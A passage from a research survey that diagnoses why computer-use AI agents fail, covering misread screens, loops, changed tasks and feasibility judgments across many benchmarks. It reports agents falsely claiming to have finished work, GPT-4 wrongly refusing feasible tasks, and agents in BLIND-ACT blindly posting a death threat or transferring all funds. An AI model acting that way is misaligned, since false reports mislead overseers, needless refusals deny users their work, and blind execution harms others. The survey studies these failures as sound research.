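Other studies report very different figures. Using GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld, Choi and colleagues found that the agent misunderstood the visible state in 73.1% of runs. Their agent was much weaker, with a success rate of 18.3%. The language model that labeled the runs could also give each one several labels. It labeled 82.6% of runs as "cognitive failure", which includes assuming that a failed action succeeded and stopping too early. Some errors that would count as misreadings under CUADebug's wider grouping therefore count as cognitive failures here. When two labels each cover most of the runs, it is hard to tell from their percentages which error came first.

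The chart case would fall into a different category in each study. Choi and colleagues would probably call it a misunderstanding of the visible state, which includes misidentifying the selected object. The nearest label in Gan and colleagues' audit is a wrong value or entity. Reviewers in the audit of 150 recorded failures might have called it a missed check, or a specification violation, because the user asked for a line chart and did not get one. Under the specification violation label, a misread highlight would count as a planning failure.

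In that audit, Dong, Ma and colleagues attributed 18 of 122 genuine failures to specification violations, eight to stopping too early and four to missed or incorrect checks. Any of these 30 failures could have started with a misread screen, but it is impossible to tell from the labels how many did.

### Omissions mistaken for misreadings

Analysts can just as easily make the opposite mistake and count real omissions as perception errors. They can explain almost any missing subgoal by supposing that the agent thought it was done, and nothing in the agent's actions will contradict that explanation.

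Yin and colleagues classify 75% of the six agents' failures on the altered websites as "belief failures". A run counts as one if the agent ended it with its completion action while a required change was missing, whether or not the agent claimed success. The category could therefore include an agent that misread the page, one that forgot a subgoal, and one that knew the work was unfinished and stopped, even though the name suggests a false belief.

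*DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span phones, computers and smart-home devices, separates some of these failures. In 58.3% of failed runs, the agent declared the task complete although the final state did not meet the requirements. The study sorts these runs by the earliest major deviation behind the failure. Its categories include omitting a required subgoal, producing a wrong result and not confirming that a result had persisted, but it has no category for misreading the screen. A run in which the agent skipped a subgoal because it misread a page could therefore be classified as an omission.

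An agent's declaration of success is weak evidence that it believes it succeeded. *Done, But Not Sure* found that embodied agents often reported success after making no progress at all. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the episode, and the study could not determine which from their behaviour. A web agent that closes with "The task is complete" may likewise be producing the usual last line of a run. Better evidence of its belief about a subgoal is what it wrote about that subgoal at the step where it moved on.

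An agent's progress estimates also don't establish whether it misread a screen or dropped a subgoal. Among the 102 failed runs in their best setting, Gan and colleagues found 18 in which the agent recorded at least 80% progress in its notes and seven in which it recorded 100%. Some of these agents had missed a click or left a form unsaved. The agents overestimated their progress, but an agent can do this even if it reads every page correctly, because it can leave a subgoal off its list and still complete 100% of the list.

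Checking whether the needed information was on the screen helps to distinguish a misread screen from an abandoned subgoal. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge whether an agent succeeded, includes a task that required running "git status", a command that lists changed files in a software project. The agent never ran the command, so the terminal showed no output from it to misread. The agent skipped the step, then gave a false account of its work that made the run look successful. In another *OSReward* case, the agent reached the Yahoo Finance statistics page for Nvidia's shares but misread beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market. The correct value was on the page, so this was an error of perception.

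Mistaking an omission for a misreading leads to the wrong fix. If the agent in task 149 never planned to run the report, a sharper screenshot would not make it press the button. It would need a list of required steps to check before it stops. If it instead mistook an old table for the February report, the list might not help, because the agent would mark the report as done.

When the evidence fits both explanations, the analyst should leave the cause undecided. Dong, Ma and colleagues labeled eight of their 122 genuine failures ambiguous because they could not tell from the published records which group of causes each failure belonged to.

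## Dead ends, loops and repeated actions

An agent can also leave subgoals undone because it gets stuck, like the GPT-4 agent that kept retyping "DMV area" into a search box. It reaches a dead end, a page or state from which it makes no further progress, and often repeats actions until it runs out of steps.

Stuck runs can look alike in an action log but have different causes. In one version of a coffee order, the shop has no office address on file, so the agent has to add one.

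| Cause | What the agent does | Evidence in the record | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot find the route | Opens the order history, the help pages and the account menu, but never the address book | A series of pages, none of them the right one | A map of the site or a set of directions |
| It has no alternative plan | Reads an error message from the address form, then submits the same form again | Reasoning that admits the failure and proposes the same approach | Another method, or a clearer error message |
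| It does not notice that its action did nothing | Keeps clicking a "Save" button that does not respond | An unchanged screen, and reasoning that treats each click as if it should have worked | A check of the screen after every action |

*WebOperator* (2025) describes a WebArena run in which the agent filled in the URL, title and text of a forum post, submitted it and got a generic error. The error appeared only after submission, so the agent could not tell which field had caused it and kept retrying until it failed. A reminder to check the screen would not have helped, since the agent already knew that the post had not gone through.

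### Planning loops and unnoticed failures

In their audit of 150 recorded failures, Dong, Ma and colleagues classify repetition by its cause, regardless of the number of repeats. If the agent cannot develop an alternative strategy, they call it a planning loop. If the agent has a workable plan but fails to notice that an action had no effect, they call it no-op repetition and count it as a failure of verification and feedback.

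In one run on WorkArena, an office-task benchmark, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page showed "No Results" and the screenshot stayed the same. The audit gives this as an example of no-op repetition. The category depends on what the agent writes as well as what it clicks. The same 27 clicks would have been a planning loop if the agent had written after the fifth that the search had found nothing and that it knew no other way to look.

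The audit assigned these causes to the 122 genuine failures:

| Group | Runs | Share | Specific causes and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification and feedback | 48 | 39.3% | No-op repetition 36; stopping too early 8; missed or incorrect check 4 |
| Planning and specification | 43 | 35.2% | Planning loop 20; specification violation 18; plan that relies on a nonexistent feature 5 |
| Execution and grounding | 17 | 13.9% | Wrong target 9; invalid arguments or unavailable action 6; lost context 2 |
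| Ambiguous | 8 | 6.6% | |
| Other | 6 | 4.9% | |

No-op repetition is the largest single cause, accounting for 36 of the 122 failures (29.5%). Adding planning loops brings the total to 56 (46%). That total is more reliable than the split between the two, because reviewers can see repetition in the record but have to infer the reason for it. Relabeling just three of the no-op runs as planning loops would make planning the largest group, with 46 runs to verification's 45. The audit's two language models agreed only moderately on causes, so a shift of three runs is plausible.

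The audit is therefore good evidence that agents often get stuck, but weaker evidence that they fail to notice problems more often than they fail to plan around them. Some no-op runs may also have begun when the agent misread the screen and thought an unchanged page had changed.

### Scrolling loops on WebArena-Lite

Gan and colleagues found a different kind of repetition. They gave each of the 102 failed runs in their best setting one main cause.

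| Main cause | What the agent did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll oscillation | Scrolled up and down without finding new evidence or changing its approach | 32 | 31.4% |
| Unfinished exploration | Ran out of steps before reaching the page or state it needed | 13 | 12.7% |
| Premature answer | Answered before finding the evidence or confirming an action | 13 | 12.7% |
| Invalid action | Issued a command that the system could not execute | 9 | 8.8% |
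| Incomplete form or edit | Left out a required entry, save or confirmation | 8 | 7.8% |
| Exact repetition | Repeated the same action in the same state | 7 | 6.9% |
| Wrong value or entity | Chose a similar but incorrect item, date or count | 6 | 5.9% |
| Click without effect | Clicked without changing anything and did not repair it | 4 | 3.9% |
| Repeated searches | Reworded its query without getting closer to an answer | 3 | 2.9% |
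| Unsupported guess | Gave an answer that no page supported | 3 | 2.9% |
| Navigation loop | Moved back and forth between pages | 2 | 2.0% |
| Other | | 2 | 2.0% |

Scroll oscillation, exact repetition, repeated searches and navigation loops account for 44 of the 102 runs (43%), close to the 46% in the other audit, but few of these runs involve an action that did nothing. Exact repetition and clicks without effect, the nearest equivalents of no-op repetition, account for only 11 runs. The agent's built-in check after every action may be part of the reason, since it should make a click without effect easier to notice. This is only a guess, because the two audits also used different agents, tasks and definitions.

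"Scroll oscillation" describes what the agent did but doesn't identify the cause. The information may have been on another page that the agent hadn't found how to reach. It may have been on the current page and the agent overlooked it, which would make the root cause a perception error. Or the agent may have forgotten which parts of the page it had already read. An analyst can start by checking whether the answer ever appeared in an observation.

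A lack of hints cannot explain most of the 102 failures. The agent had written hints (Guide Text) for 143 of the 165 tasks, so even if it failed all 22 of the others, at least 80 of its failures came on tasks with hints.

### How far stuck runs got

A run that never found the right page and a run that needed one more click both score zero. To tell them apart, Gan and colleagues divide each task into *m* subgoals that a reviewer can verify. For subgoal *k*, the value *z*ₖ(*t*) is 1 if the evidence shows that the subgoal is met after step *t*, and 0 otherwise. Progress is the share of subgoals met at that point:

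*P*(*t*) = (*z*₁(*t*) + *z*₂(*t*) + … + *z*ₘ(*t*)) / *m*

The change at each step is Δ(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *P*(*t* − 1), which is negative when the agent undoes something. All subgoals count equally unless the task specifies weights, and a subgoal with missing or ambiguous evidence counts as unmet.

With both addresses on file, the coffee order has three subgoals, and a stuck run might go like this:

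| Step | What happens | Subgoals met | *P*(*t*) | Δ(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The agent adds the filters | 1 of 3 | 33% | +33 points |
| 6 | It selects the office address | 2 of 3 | 67% | +33 points |
| 9 | It reloads the page, which resets the address to home | 1 of 3 | 33% | −33 points |
| 10–25 | It scrolls up and down the checkout page | 1 of 3 | 33% | 0 |

The run ends at 33%, but its maximum verified progress is 67%. Gan and colleagues also record the maximum so that a later setback does not hide the agent's earlier progress.

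In the 40 failed runs that used all 25 actions and could be analyzed, mean maximum progress was 56.2%, so the agents had typically done a good part of the work before running out of actions. Eight runs reached at least 80%. None reached 100%, so stopping earlier would not have turned any of the 40 into a success.

The count of eight probably understates how many runs came close to finishing. If subgoals are weighted equally, a run can reach 80% without finishing only when the task has at least five subgoals. A run that missed only one confirmation on a two-subgoal task would score 50%.

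In seven of the 102 failed runs, the agent's own notes recorded 100% progress, though some of those seven may have stopped before the limit.

The notes are still useful for finding where a run stalled. On tasks with usable notes, the first action added an average of 23.6 percentage points of reported progress, the second 19.0, and the sixth only 4.2. Gan and colleagues suggest that when fast early progress levels off, a monitor should have the agent check whether it has finished or try another approach. Extra steps give an agent more chances to recover, but also to loop or undo correct work.

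On OSWorld, a higher step limit can help a lot at first. *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested a desktop agent with different models and step limits. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, success rose from 64.1% at 15 steps to 71.1% at 50, but only to 71.7% at 100. With Gemini 3 Flash, the weaker model, success kept improving past 50 steps, rising from 43.2% to 63.1% and then to 68.8% at the same limits.

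### Whether navigation is the bottleneck

*WebNavigator* (2026) attributes much of the gap between agents and people to "topological blindness", meaning that an agent sees one page at a time and has to discover a site's layout by trial and error. It makes a version of the argument that a map should fix most failures if agents mostly get stuck because they cannot find the right page.

WebNavigator's remedy is to explore each site in advance. A program without a language model clicks through the site and records the pages it finds and the actions that connect them. During a task, the agent describes the page it needs. The system retrieves the closest matches, a model picks one, and the software takes the agent there by the shortest recorded path.

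WebNavigator's map helped most on tasks that span several sites. With GPT-4o, WebNavigator completed 50.0% of these tasks, compared with 25.0% for AgentOccam, an earlier agent running on the same model. In one task, the agent must find the route from Allentown to a particular customer's home. The address is in the store's management site, while directions come from the map site. An agent without WebNavigator's map stopped too early, which shows that not knowing the way through the sites does not always produce a loop.

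Across all of WebArena, the advantage was smaller. WebNavigator completed 49.9% of tasks and AgentOccam completed 42.9%, so WebNavigator failed about an eighth fewer tasks. The map may not account for the whole difference, because the two agents differ in other ways.

WebNavigator's best version, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 63.3% of the tasks. A manual review of its failures found these causes:

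| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Failed after reaching the right page | 58.7% |
| Faulty annotation or environment | 19.8% |
| Did not retrieve or select the right page | 12.4% |
| Ran out of steps | 9.1% |

The largest group includes wrong answers, badly formatted output, missed constraints and mistaken judgments that the task was complete. This agent had a map that removed most of the navigation problem, so the 12.4% does not estimate how often navigation causes an ordinary agent to fail. Many other failures remained even with the map.

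*WEBXSKILL* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent stored procedures, such as searching a shop for a product, that it can use to run a sequence of actions in one go. On 154 WebArena tasks, this raised GPT-5's success rate from 59.7% to 69.5%. The most common remaining failure was a wrong answer at the end of a correct workflow. In 38% of the failures, a stored procedure ran successfully and the agent went wrong afterward. In another 36%, the agent never used a stored procedure, and some of those runs may well have been navigation failures.

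Guide Text shows a similar pattern. With up to 25 actions, Gan and colleagues' agent solved 20 tasks only with the guide and 14 only without it. On those 20 tasks, it averaged 8.9 actions with the guide and 15.0 without it, so good directions saved a lot of searching. But an incomplete guide could also send the agent to the wrong place. When asked for the café nearest to Hunt Library, the guide led it to choose one that the evidence did not support.

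By contrast, *GTA* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the GTA1 agent, found that agents did not reach all the pages they needed in 90 of 100 sampled failures. Some followed links that only looked relevant, and others got stuck in navigation loops. Many GTA tasks require evidence from two or more sites, and WebNavigator's map helped most on tasks of this kind. Navigation therefore seems to be a serious bottleneck when a task spans several sites, and a smaller one when the agent only has to find and use a page on a single site.

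In the earlier *NNetNav* study, Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model to browse and reviewed four to six of its failures on each website. The model handled page elements and searches well, but it struggled to move through a site without loops and redundant steps. The researchers deliberately chose failures with distinct patterns, so their review does not show how common loops were.

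### Detecting loops automatically

Repetition is one of the few failures that a simple program can look for. Dong, Ma and colleagues propose scanning each run for actions that repeat while the observation stays the same. The scan needs no language model, so it takes very little compute, and it frees human reviewers for failures that require judgment. They did not test the scan against their own labels, so its accuracy is unknown.

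Slow pages cause false alarms. If a click has worked but the next screenshot still shows the old page, an agent that clicks again will look stuck. *GUITester* (2026), a study of agents that look for defects in apps, found that some agents also could not distinguish an action that had not taken effect yet from one that never would. Waiting briefly and taking another screenshot would resolve many of these cases.

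The scan would also miss many loops. Scrolling normally changes the screenshot, so an agent that scrolls up and down for 20 steps may never produce two identical screenshots in a row. A detector designed for the most common cause in the 150-run audit could therefore miss the most common cause in the WebArena-Lite audit.

*DeLoop* (2026) offers a definition that covers both. A step counts as looping if the agent repeats any earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same observation as before. If an agent scrolls down, up and down again, the third step counts because it returns the same view as the first. Clicking "Next" through ten pages of results does not count, because each click shows a new page. The rule could wrongly flag an agent that is comparing products and returns to the same list after opening each one. It can also miss a loop when a clock or rotating advertisement changes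 the page, because it requires exact matches.

*BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules to sort 100 runs of a small model on live websites. In 29 runs, the model clicked the same point at least four times without changing the page. In 22, it went back at least three times, and 20 ended with five or more scrolls in a row. The rules therefore classed 71% of the runs as unproductive repetition. But they classed only 11 runs as completed, while the same model succeeded on 33% of the benchmark's tasks. Unless the sample was unusually poor, some of the runs classed as failures had succeeded.

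One way to reduce false alarms is to have a language model check each alarm. In *CANDID* (2026), a second model receives the recent steps, the next proposed action and the current screenshot, and reports what has visibly changed. Recovery starts only if that model confirms a loop or recommends a change of strategy.

Han and colleagues tested software that forces a stuck agent to change course. If the agent repeats an action twice with no visible change, it must switch to another kind of interaction, such as a keyboard shortcut or a typed command. If the same screen comes up three times without progress, the agent must change its overall strategy. A separate model checks for longer patterns that these two rules miss.

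Without this loop breaker, loops appeared in 12.1% of failed tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 20.7% with Gemini 3 Flash. The loop breaker reduced these shares to about 9% and 16%. Its effect on success depended on the model and the budget:

| Model | Gain at 50 steps | Gain at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.44 points | 0.04 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.24 points | 1.82 points |

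Loops thus explain little of what still goes wrong with the stronger model when it has plenty of steps. Even in the full system, 91.9% of Sonnet's failed tasks ended with a false claim of completion. A tool that looked up instructions online raised success at 100 steps by more than the loop breaker did, by 1.63 points for Sonnet and 2.95 for Gemini. Some of the agents probably lacked a workable method, and an order to try something else does not supply one. (These differences amount to between zero and 11 tasks out of 361, so the smaller ones could be chance.)

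When software interrupts a loop that would have filled the step budget, an analyst reading the record may see only a short run that ended early. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) found that about 21% of the original WebArena agent's actions were repeats, even though the benchmark's stopping rule cuts off persistent repetition.

The phone agent in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) has a detector that raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in the same state three times within 12 steps, acts three times in a row without changing the screen (not counting deliberate waits), or encounters no more than two different screens in eight steps. After two alarms without a new screen, the software marks the current subgoal as failed and prompts the planner for the next step. If the planner moves on, the subgoal will look abandoned in the run, although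 a software counter triggered the failure and the model might otherwise have kept trying.

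## When the agent solves a different task from the one it was given

An agent can fail because it worked on the wrong task, even if it read every page correctly and never got stuck. The final state then lacks something the checker requires, so the failure can look like a misread screen or an abandoned subgoal.

An agent can solve the wrong task when the instruction allows several readings. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was told to add a "note" to a slide and added a comment, but the checker looked for speaker notes. An agent can also drop a requirement that the instruction states. People do this too. When Zhou and colleagues had students try WebArena tasks, some gave only a customer's name when the task asked for the name and email address.

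An agent may also substitute an easier task. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports agents that returned an answer instead of updating a page as the task required. An agent may also misjudge whether the task is possible. In *Just Do It!?*, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to find a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, long before the site existed, and kept scrolling without noticing that the task was impossible. Other agents wrongly report that a task is impossible.

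### Instructions with several readings

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on the same OSWorld tasks to find out why an agent that succeeds once can fail the next time. Agent S3, using GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks but in all ten on only about 36%, so it had both successes and failures on roughly 42% of tasks.

To test whether unclear wording was partly responsible, they had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions so that each stated what the checking script required. They corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand, because 20 made the task impossible and five made it too easy. Three models then attempted each version three times.

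| Model | Success in a single run, original → clarified | Success in all three runs, original → clarified | Net gain in tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% | 22 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% | 9 |

The last column comes from McNemar's test, which compares the same tasks under two conditions. If *b* tasks become consistently solved and *c* tasks stop being so, the test statistic is

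χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Tasks whose status stays the same do not count. By this test, the gains for GPT-5 and Claude were statistically significant, but Kimi's was not. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which was also used, counts partial progress, such as a rise from one success in three to two. By that test, Kimi's gain was significant, but Claude's was not.

Clearer wording removed about a quarter of GPT-5's single-run failures and about a tenth of the other two models' failures. Some of that gain came from working around faulty checkers rather than resolving ambiguity. One task asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but its checker accepts exactly three items, so agents that understood the request and listed five addresses failed. When the rewritten instruction asked for three, success rose from none of three runs to all three.

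In another task, Claude had to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". It turned off the system's dimming setting, but the script checks the setting for how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive. Claude took the instruction literally, so it would be wrong to classify this failure as a reinterpretation of the task.

The researchers also let agents retry a failed task up to five times. Some agents learned only that they had failed, while others got feedback from a simulated user about what was wrong. GPT-5's success rate was 73.0% with feedback and 64.5% without it. The other two models improved by about four and ten points with feedback. Extra attempts alone therefore don't explain the improvement.

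In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to "make Times New Roman the default font". It changed the default style of the open document, but the checker required a change to the default for all new documents. After the feedback, GPT-5 changed the right setting. The first attempt alone does not show that GPT-5 usually takes "default" to mean the current document, because on another attempt it might have chosen the global setting without help.

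Before concluding that an agent reinterpreted its task, an analyst should ask whether a reasonable user could have meant what the agent did. If so, the instruction's wording is at least partly at fault. If not, further runs with the same instruction can show whether the agent keeps substituting the same task or did so only once.

Agents often have no way to resolve an ambiguous instruction. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) includes an OSWorld prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that forbids the agent from asking the user for clarification, though it may declare a task infeasible. With that prompt, the agent has to guess what an ambiguous instruction means, so choosing one reading is weak evidence that it overlooked the others.

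### Dropped requirements and easier substitutes

If the instruction is clear, the analyst can check the finished work against each requirement. But a missed requirement has several possible explanations, and the failures in *WebArena-Pro* show how hard it can be to identify the right one.

The study ran five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on 300 web tasks each. Of the 1,500 runs, 633 failed, and 59.2% of those earned partial credit. Some agents prepared a record but never saved it. Others created a file on the local computer but didn't put it in the application where the user wanted it, or gave an answer instead of making an edit.

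If the agent leaves a record unsaved, it most likely attempted the right task but didn't finish it. If it gives an answer instead of making an edit, it may have substituted a different task, but it may also have forgotten the edit or believed it had already made it. Here too, the agent's first plan helps distinguish between these explanations. For example, if the agent planned to "find the correct price and report it", it had changed the task before opening the page.

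The students who attempted WebArena tasks also made such errors, so these errors are not peculiar to language models. About half of the students' failures came from misinterpreting the request, giving an incomplete answer or leaving the work partly done. For example, some gave a travel distance when the task asked for a travel time.

### Declaring a possible task impossible

In 2023, when its prompt told it to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 wrongly rejected more than half of WebArena's feasible tasks. Zhou and colleagues also reported success separately for possible and impossible tasks, with and without that instruction. Their percentages correspond to the following counts, for agents that reasoned in writing before they acted:

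| Model | Told to stop if impossible | Impossible tasks handled correctly (of 36) | Possible tasks completed (of 776) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 28 | 67 |
| GPT-4 | No | 16 | 101 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 21 | 50 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 3 | 47 |

With the instruction in the prompt, GPT-4 got 12 more impossible tasks right but 34 fewer possible ones, so it did worse overall. GPT-3.5 got 18 more impossible tasks right, with no net loss on possible ones. Without the instruction, GPT-4 could still explain why some tasks were impossible, while GPT-3.5 tended to invent answers, repeat invalid actions or run out of steps.

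An agent can also wrongly declare a task impossible because it misread the screen. In the coffee example, the agent overlooks the office address and concludes that the shop has none on file. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of GPT-4's false declarations of impossibility began this way.

### Attempting an impossible task

More recent studies mostly report the opposite error, which CUADebug also found in OSWorld runs. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested for it directly, using phone screenshots and ordinary instructions altered so that the agent should stop. Some instructions contradicted themselves, such as a request to click "delete" to save a file. Others conflicted with the screen, such as a request to click the red button when every button was blue.

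The agent had to choose one next action, and the correct choice for an altered instruction was to terminate. The ten models averaged more than 70% on the ordinary instructions but less than 10% on the altered ones. Huang and colleagues then prompted the agent to check feasibility first.

| Model | Prompt | Ordinary instructions | Self-contradictory instructions | Instructions that conflict with the screen |
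|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Default | 76.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | Check feasibility | 76.2% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Default | 69.7% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Check feasibility | 67.2% | 58.5% | 42.2% |

The prompt hardly affected these models' performance on ordinary instructions, if at all, unlike the one that led GPT-4 to reject so many feasible tasks in 2023. Newer models may be better at judging feasibility. The test was also easier in one respect, because the conflict was visible in the instruction or on a single screen. On WebArena, an agent may have to search a whole site before it can tell that something is missing.

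A prompt did not help every agent. AgentCPM-GUI, a model trained for phone use, stayed below 1% on both kinds of altered instruction. Huang and colleagues got larger gains by also intervening inside the models. When a model's internal activity resembled the pattern they had recorded for conflicting instructions, they shifted it toward stopping. With the prompt alone, Qwen3-VL-32B stopped correctly on 47.0% of self-contradictory instructions and 36.6% of those that conflicted with the screen. Adding the intervention raised these rates to 84.2% and 71.4%. The model's internal activity therefore seems to have contained usable information about the conflicts in many instructions that it would otherwise have acted on.

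Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, report a more successful feasibility check, tested on OSWorld itself. Before their agent changed anything, a separate stage inspected files and windows, searched the web, and decided whether the task was feasible. It refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and none of the 334 possible ones. But the part of the agent that carried out tasks never declared failure in about 9,100 calls to the model, so all seven impossible tasks that the check missed failed. In one failed run, the agent wrote, "I should declare the task as infeasible", and then reported the task done.

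A second opinion also helped agents that call software tools instead of operating a screen. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) made solvable tasks impossible by removing a tool the agent needed. Multi-agent systems wrongly continued on 17.5% of these tasks, compared with 54.6% for a single agent.

Whether an agent gives up too easily or never gives up depends heavily on the prompt and on whether the system includes a separate feasibility check. The evidence doesn't show a simple shift from the first error to the second. An analyst comparing how often two agents give up needs to know what their developers told them about impossible tasks.

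### BLIND-ACT

Sometimes the agent follows an instruction it should have questioned. *Just Do It!?* calls this blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of feasibility, safety, reliability or context. The paper's benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks built on OSWorld, 30 for each of three patterns of this behavior.

In the first pattern, the problem is in the context, as when an agent has to copy a file's text into a comment on someone's post and the text is a death threat. In the second, the instruction leaves something out. A GPT-4.1 agent told to send Julia the money the user owed her, with no amount given, transferred the whole $2,350 in the account. The third covers contradictory or impossible goals, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

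OpenAI's o4-mini judged the runs using the instruction, an explanation of what to look for in that task, and the agent's reasoning, actions and accessibility trees. It assessed separately whether the agent had shown an intention to pursue the undesired goal and whether the agent had fully carried it out. Across nine models, the rates averaged 80.8% for intention and 41.3% for completion. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of intention, at 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, at 95.5%.

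These rates don't apply to ordinary computer use, because the researchers tested candidate tasks on several agents and kept only those that reliably produced the behaviour. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

The judge was stricter than people on impossible tasks. Three researchers labeled 48 GPT-4.1 runs, and the judge agreed with their majority on 93.75% of the labels for intention. On the 16 runs with contradictory or impossible goals, agreement was 81.25%, and in all three disagreements the judge flagged a run that the people did not. One source of disagreement was a request to crop an image to negative dimensions, where some agents opened the image editor and loaded the picture before they noticed the problem and stopped. People usually accepted this, but the judge flagged agents for not noticing sooner. The 87.4% average for this pattern is therefore probably too high by human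 standards.

Prompting helped only partly. When the prompt told agents to consider safety, feasibility and context, the average rate of intention fell to 65.2%. Adding an instruction to pause and reflect before every step brought it to 61.4%. The effect varied widely between models. With the reflective prompt, Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, while that of the small model Qwen2.5-7B rose slightly.

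The researchers also checked whether three of the agents had recognized the problem before going ahead. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini showed the behaviour in 213 runs between them, and recognized the harm or contradiction in only 27. An agent could read the screen correctly and still miss the problem. In the death-threat task, GPT-4.1 quoted the file's text accurately, then worked out where to click and which keyboard shortcuts to use, but never considered whether it should post the text.

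Researchers also disagree about what an agent should do when it can't or shouldn't follow an instruction. An agent that is told to set an air conditioner to 160°F and chooses 70°F has changed the task, but BLIND-ACT counts this as safe. Huang and colleagues require an agent to stop when an instruction is infeasible, and count any substitute as an error. An analyst therefore needs to know the benchmark's rule before labeling a sensible substitute a failure.

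### Telling a changed goal from a misread screen

*EgoUseBench*, a benchmark that gives agents first-person video, labels perception errors and intent errors separately. In a perception error, the agent acts on a visual detail that the video contradicts. In an intent error, it picks one of several possible targets without finding out which one the user meant, or keeps following a request that the user has since changed.

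The study labeled 665 failures, not counting those of one weak model, which all fell into a single category. These included 221 intent errors and 70 perception errors. The largest group, with 316, consists mostly of runs in which the agent chose an item on the website that did not match the request. The agent could have misread the listing or ignored part of the request, so even this scheme leaves the cause of many failures undecided.

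To separate the two explanations in a recorded run, an analyst can look for the point at which the substitute first appears. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes a WorkArena run in which the agent had to use a column called "Company Eye". No such column existed, and the agent selected "Company". The study concludes that the agent hallucinated the missing column. The click alone would also fit other explanations, which these invented lines of reasoning would distinguish:

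| When the substitute appears | What the agent writes | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent sees the columns | "I need to find the Company column" | It changed the task when it read the instruction |
| After it sees them, with a false claim | "Company Eye is in the list, so I'll select it" | It misread the screen |
| After it sees them, with a correct claim | "There is no Company Eye, so I'll use Company" | It knowingly chose a substitute |

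If the substitute comes before the misread observation, the misreading can't have caused it. The substitute may even have contributed to the misreading, since an agent that already expects to use "Company" may pay less attention to what the list contains. If the substitute comes afterward, the misreading may have caused it, but the analyst still has to check whether the agent used the false claim as its reason.

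The order is less informative when an agent writes little at the start. In BLIND-ACT, the judge first detected the undesired intention at step 2.0 on average for GPT-4.1 and at step 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers attribute such differences to planning style. GPT-4.1 tends to write a full plan at once, such as "open the settings and create an impossibly large partition", while Claude writes only "open settings" and mentions the partition at the next step. An agent that plans like Claude may have changed the task when it first read the instruction, but show no sign of this until after it has seen, and perhaps misread, a screen.

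## Lost information in workflows of hundreds of steps

An agent can understand its task and read every screen correctly and still miss a subgoal because it lacks a fact it needs. It may never have found the fact, it may have found and later lost it, or the fact may have changed after the agent read it. Longer tasks make all three more likely because the agent has to keep track of more facts over more steps. The most detailed evidence comes from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long workflows that XLANG Lab released in June 2026.

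### The benchmark and its scores

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 workflows, such as filing an expense claim, filling in a visa application or rebuilding a machine part from a drawing. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the median task in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task, compared with about 30 on the older tasks. Agents use ordinary desktop programs and 31 self-hosted websites, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and an online bank. In ten tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working. In six, the agent must notice that something is missing or wrong and ask a simulated user about it.

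When a run ends, the software compares the final state with an average of 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the weighted share of checkpoints that pass, and a task counts as completed only if all of them do. A few lost details can therefore prevent completion while leaving the partial score high. As an illustration, if an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it would complete only about a quarter of its tasks (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25), although real checkpoints depend on one another.

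*OSWorld 2.0* reports that the best agent at release, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% but completed only 13.0%.

Completion rates fall steeply as workflows get longer. Opus 4.7 completed 20% of the workflows that take people less than 45 minutes, and GPT-5.5 completed 24%. Both completed about 5% of the workflows that take 137 to 163 minutes, and neither completed any of the 17 longest. The groups are small, and a model that completes 14% of tasks overall would fail 17 in a row about 8% of the time by chance. Longer workflows also give an agent more chances to make other errors, so the drop doesn't show that lost information is the cause.

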